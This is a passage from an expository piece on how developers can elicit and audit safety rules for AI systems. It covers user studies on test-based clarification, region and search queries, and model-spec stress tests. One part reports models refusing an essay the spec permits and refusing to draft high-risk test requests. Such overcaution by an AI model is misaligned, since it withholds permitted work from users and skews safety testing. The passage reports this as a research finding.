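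One request, for example, was for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". It didn't specify whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc", which has three sequences instead of two. A user who might not have thought to mention this can easily answer when asked.

In the user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different method for each. Each task had five programs, supposedly written by a language model, and one was correct. The programmer had to identify it or say that none was correct.

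| What the programmer did first | Average correctness | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged whether two tests were right | 0.84 | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the correct output for two tests | 0.64 | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant, but the improvement to 0.64 was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced reported mental load, but the differences in time were not significant. Correct answers to the tests removed only one or two of the five programs, which would raise the success rate of a random guess from 20% to at most 33%. The shorter list therefore probably accounts for only part of the gain. The tests may also have made the task clearer.

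As with the business students' objectives, people often failed to produce something that they could recognise. On one task, two programmers who had seen no tests wrote their own, but neither wrote one that exposed the bug. On another, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer judged it correctly, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3.

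Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed if the tool had proposed 3 at the start. But on a different task, everyone who saw tests with wrong answers rejected them. For safety rules, a developer can avoid that risk by showing the behaviour without a proposed verdict, since the reviewer only has to say whether it is acceptable.

The correct program was always among the five, so the study didn't test what happens when every candidate is wrong. A mistaken answer could leave only wrong candidates, because it removed every program that behaved correctly on the test. The researchers therefore consider it essential to let users skip a test when they are unsure.

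They also tested TiCoder on two larger collections of tasks with four language models. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the top-ranked program was correct rose by an average of 46 percentage points. A program answered these questions by consulting the reference solution, so the figure measures how much correct answers help, not how often people give them.

### Asking about a whole region

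A learner can also ask about many cases at once without asking about the whole rule set. In a *region query*, it describes a group of cases and asks whether they all have a particular label. For the office agent, it might ask whether sending is always unacceptable when only routine actions come between reading and sending. A "yes" excludes the rule that stops applying after fifty actions and every other rule with such a limit, which no finite number of single cases could do.

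*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) shows how much region queries can reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. When a hidden straight line divides n points on a plane into acceptable and unacceptable ones, a learner that asks about single points needs, in the worst case, a number of questions proportional to n.

With region queries, the learner draws two lines that divide the plane into four regions with roughly equal numbers of points. The hidden line can cross each of these lines only once, so it misses at least one region, and all the points there have the same label. For each region, the learner asks whether all the points are acceptable and whether all are unacceptable. After at most eight questions, it knows the labels of about a quarter of the points, and it repeats the process with the rest. A million points take about 48 rounds, or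 roughly 400 questions.

Region queries also reduce the number of questions needed for other kinds of rule. The *VC dimension* d of a class of rules is the largest number of cases that its rules can sort in every possible way. Kontonis and colleagues prove that a learner can label n cases with a number of region queries proportional to d log n, using regions whose VC dimension is at most 6d. For some classes, if the regions are much simpler than the rules, the number of queries grows as a power of n. Asking fewer questions can therefore make each one harder to understand.

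Their general theorem covers only the n cases in the learner's pool. If nobody has put a harmful behaviour in the pool, labelling every case correctly doesn't show whether the rules forbid it. The results are also purely theoretical, with no tests on people.

The question "Is everything in this region acceptable?" is a completeness query about a smaller set, and a "yes" is false if the reviewer has overlooked even one exception. In Baader and Sertkaya's work, biologists sometimes confirmed false claims of this general kind. Small regions may still be easier to judge, particularly if the reviewer can list everything in them.

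### Looking for a mistake

Another option is to show a person a batch of cases with proposed verdicts and ask for one that is wrong. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) describes a closely related query that Balcan and Hanneke introduced in 2012. The learner names a label and a batch of cases, and the oracle returns a case from the batch that has that label, if there is one.

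With these queries, the learner can use the same majority vote among candidates as with equivalence queries. It marks each case in the batch as most candidates would, then asks for an unacceptable case among those it marked acceptable and an acceptable case among the rest. About 20 mistakes are again enough for a million candidates.

The reviewer is given the cases but still has to read them. At ten seconds each, a batch of 300 takes 50 minutes, and the reviewer may miss the one mistake in it. Kontonis and colleagues consider such queries impractical because the learner essentially has to send its whole data set to the person answering. If the reviewer can say only whether a batch contains a mistake, the learner can find the mistake by repeatedly splitting the batch in half, which takes up to nine more questions for 300 cases.

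Beygelzimer and colleagues propose a query, SEARCH, that addresses the problem of a missing rule. The learner asks for a case that every remaining candidate rule gets wrong. For the three office rules, six messages in a row is such a case, but the sequence r, o, s isn't, because two of the rules correctly forbid it. A case that every candidate gets wrong shows that the right rule isn't on the list.

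Their algorithm starts with a very simple class of rules and moves to a more complex one whenever a search finds a case that all the candidate rules misclassify. It asks about single cases where the candidates disagree, so the person has to search only for errors that all the candidates share. This is a narrower task than finding any fault in a proposed rule.

Suppose each case has a value from 0 to 1, and the unacceptable cases are those in one unknown interval. To get the error down to 0.1%, a learner that asks only about single cases may need on the order of a thousand questions, mostly to find the interval. If somebody first supplies one unacceptable case, the learner can find both ends in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the remaining range. For three separate intervals, the algorithm needs at most about 13 searches, plus questions about single cases.

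The guarantee depends on the person finding a shared mistake whenever there is one. If a reviewer reports nothing, the algorithm proceeds as if no such mistake exists, although the reviewer may have missed it. Beygelzimer and colleagues argue that experts are often good at finding examples, for instance by searching the web for hate speech, but they prove theorems and don't test this claim. Attenberg and colleagues' paid participants did find many errors in a hate-speech classifier. This supports the idea that people can search well, but not that they find every error.

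Another advantage of letting people choose the case is that they can choose a clear one. For example, an editor reporting a message that a filter missed can pick one that is unquestionably hateful. When the learner chooses a case to distinguish between candidates, it looks for one that the candidates classify differently, and reviewers are more likely not to have settled such a case.

### Language models as learners and judges

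Language models can propose the rules, the cases or the verdicts. Liu and colleagues had them propose rules, written as text patterns. A program that already had the true pattern supplied the counterexamples, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can answer an equivalence query about an unknown target.

They point out that a teacher doesn't always need the target, because it can check a proposal against test cases or known properties of the target. For safety rules, such a teacher could catch violations of properties somebody has written down, but not harms that nobody has written down.

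One of their techniques would also help human reviewers. Their program can return a single pattern that covers S followed by any digit and then #run, instead of returning S2#run and S8#run separately. In the office example, if the log recorded each kind of routine action separately, one counterexample could be "read, do any one routine thing, then send", which would show the learner several gaps at once. Liu and colleagues also found that models sometimes propose patterns that contradict examples they were already given. So a developer who uses a model to write candidate rules should have a program check each one against the earlier verdicts, wherever the rules are formal enough.

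When the rules are in ordinary language, a model often has to judge compliance too, and different models interpret the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses.

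In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the response provided one without stating anything false. o3 judged the response compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. The researchers checked such disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the rules, not to carelessness. A developer could use these disagreements to find unclear wording, but shouldn't treat one model's verdict as the target.

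### Disagreement between models as a sign of faulty rules

Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to find faults in written rules by looking for situations in which models behave differently. They reasoned that models trained on unclear rules have more room to develop different behaviors. Their method resembles the search for distinguishing cases, but it compares whole models instead of candidate rule sets.

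The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also had the models write versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values.

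This produced over 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied subset of 300,000. They collected responses from 12 models and had a model score, from 0 to 6, how strongly each response favoured or opposed each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

To test whether disagreement pointed to faulty rules, the researchers had the three judges decide by majority vote whether responses from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. They were most interested in requests for which the judges flagged all five responses, because if five different approaches all seem to break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable way to respond.

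| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one response flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a finer comparison, the judges flagged all five responses for 9.7% of requests with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement. To find one such request, someone would therefore have to inspect about ten requests with high disagreement or about 140 with low disagreement.

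A case can be flagged five times because the rules have a gap, but also because they contradict each other, forbid something acceptable, or are clear but hard for the models to follow. Zhang and colleagues found some cases where both answering and refusing broke a principle. They traced this conflict to risks that the section on restricted content didn't list, which is closer to a gap.

In another case, the judges approved every response although the responses differed. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, and all the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The rules gave no guidance on which kind of refusal was better, but this doesn't show that they permitted anything harmful.

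The evidence also depends heavily on the judges. The share of high-disagreement requests with all five responses flagged rose from 9.7% to 49.4% when one judge's objection, rather than a majority's, was enough to flag a response. The researchers examined examples themselves and found real contradictions and ambiguities, but they don't report how often a panel of people would have confirmed the judges' verdicts.

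A search limited to cases where models disagree will miss any fault that leads every model to respond in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges in the compliance check flagged these refusals because the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits.

### Blind spots that models and people share

A language model can propose thousands of cases, but they add little if the model leaves out the same cases as the reviewers. None of these studies measured how often that happens. There is reason to expect some overlap, because models learn largely from what people have written, and developers also train them on people's judgements. Models may therefore rarely propose cases involving harms that people rarely discuss.

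Models also have blind spots. The models that Zhang and colleagues used to write requests refused to produce many high-risk ones, so dangerous biological and chemical requests were under-represented. A human expert would probably have thought of these topics immediately. The researchers used several models, which increases variety but doesn't help with topics that all of them avoid.

A developer could measure the overlap by planting gaps in a rule set and having people and a model search for them separately. Suppose the people miss 16 of 40 planted gaps and the model misses 20. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about eight in common, and the model would find the other eight gaps that the people missed. If they have 15 misses in common, the model has found only one gap that the people missed, even though it found half of all the gaps.
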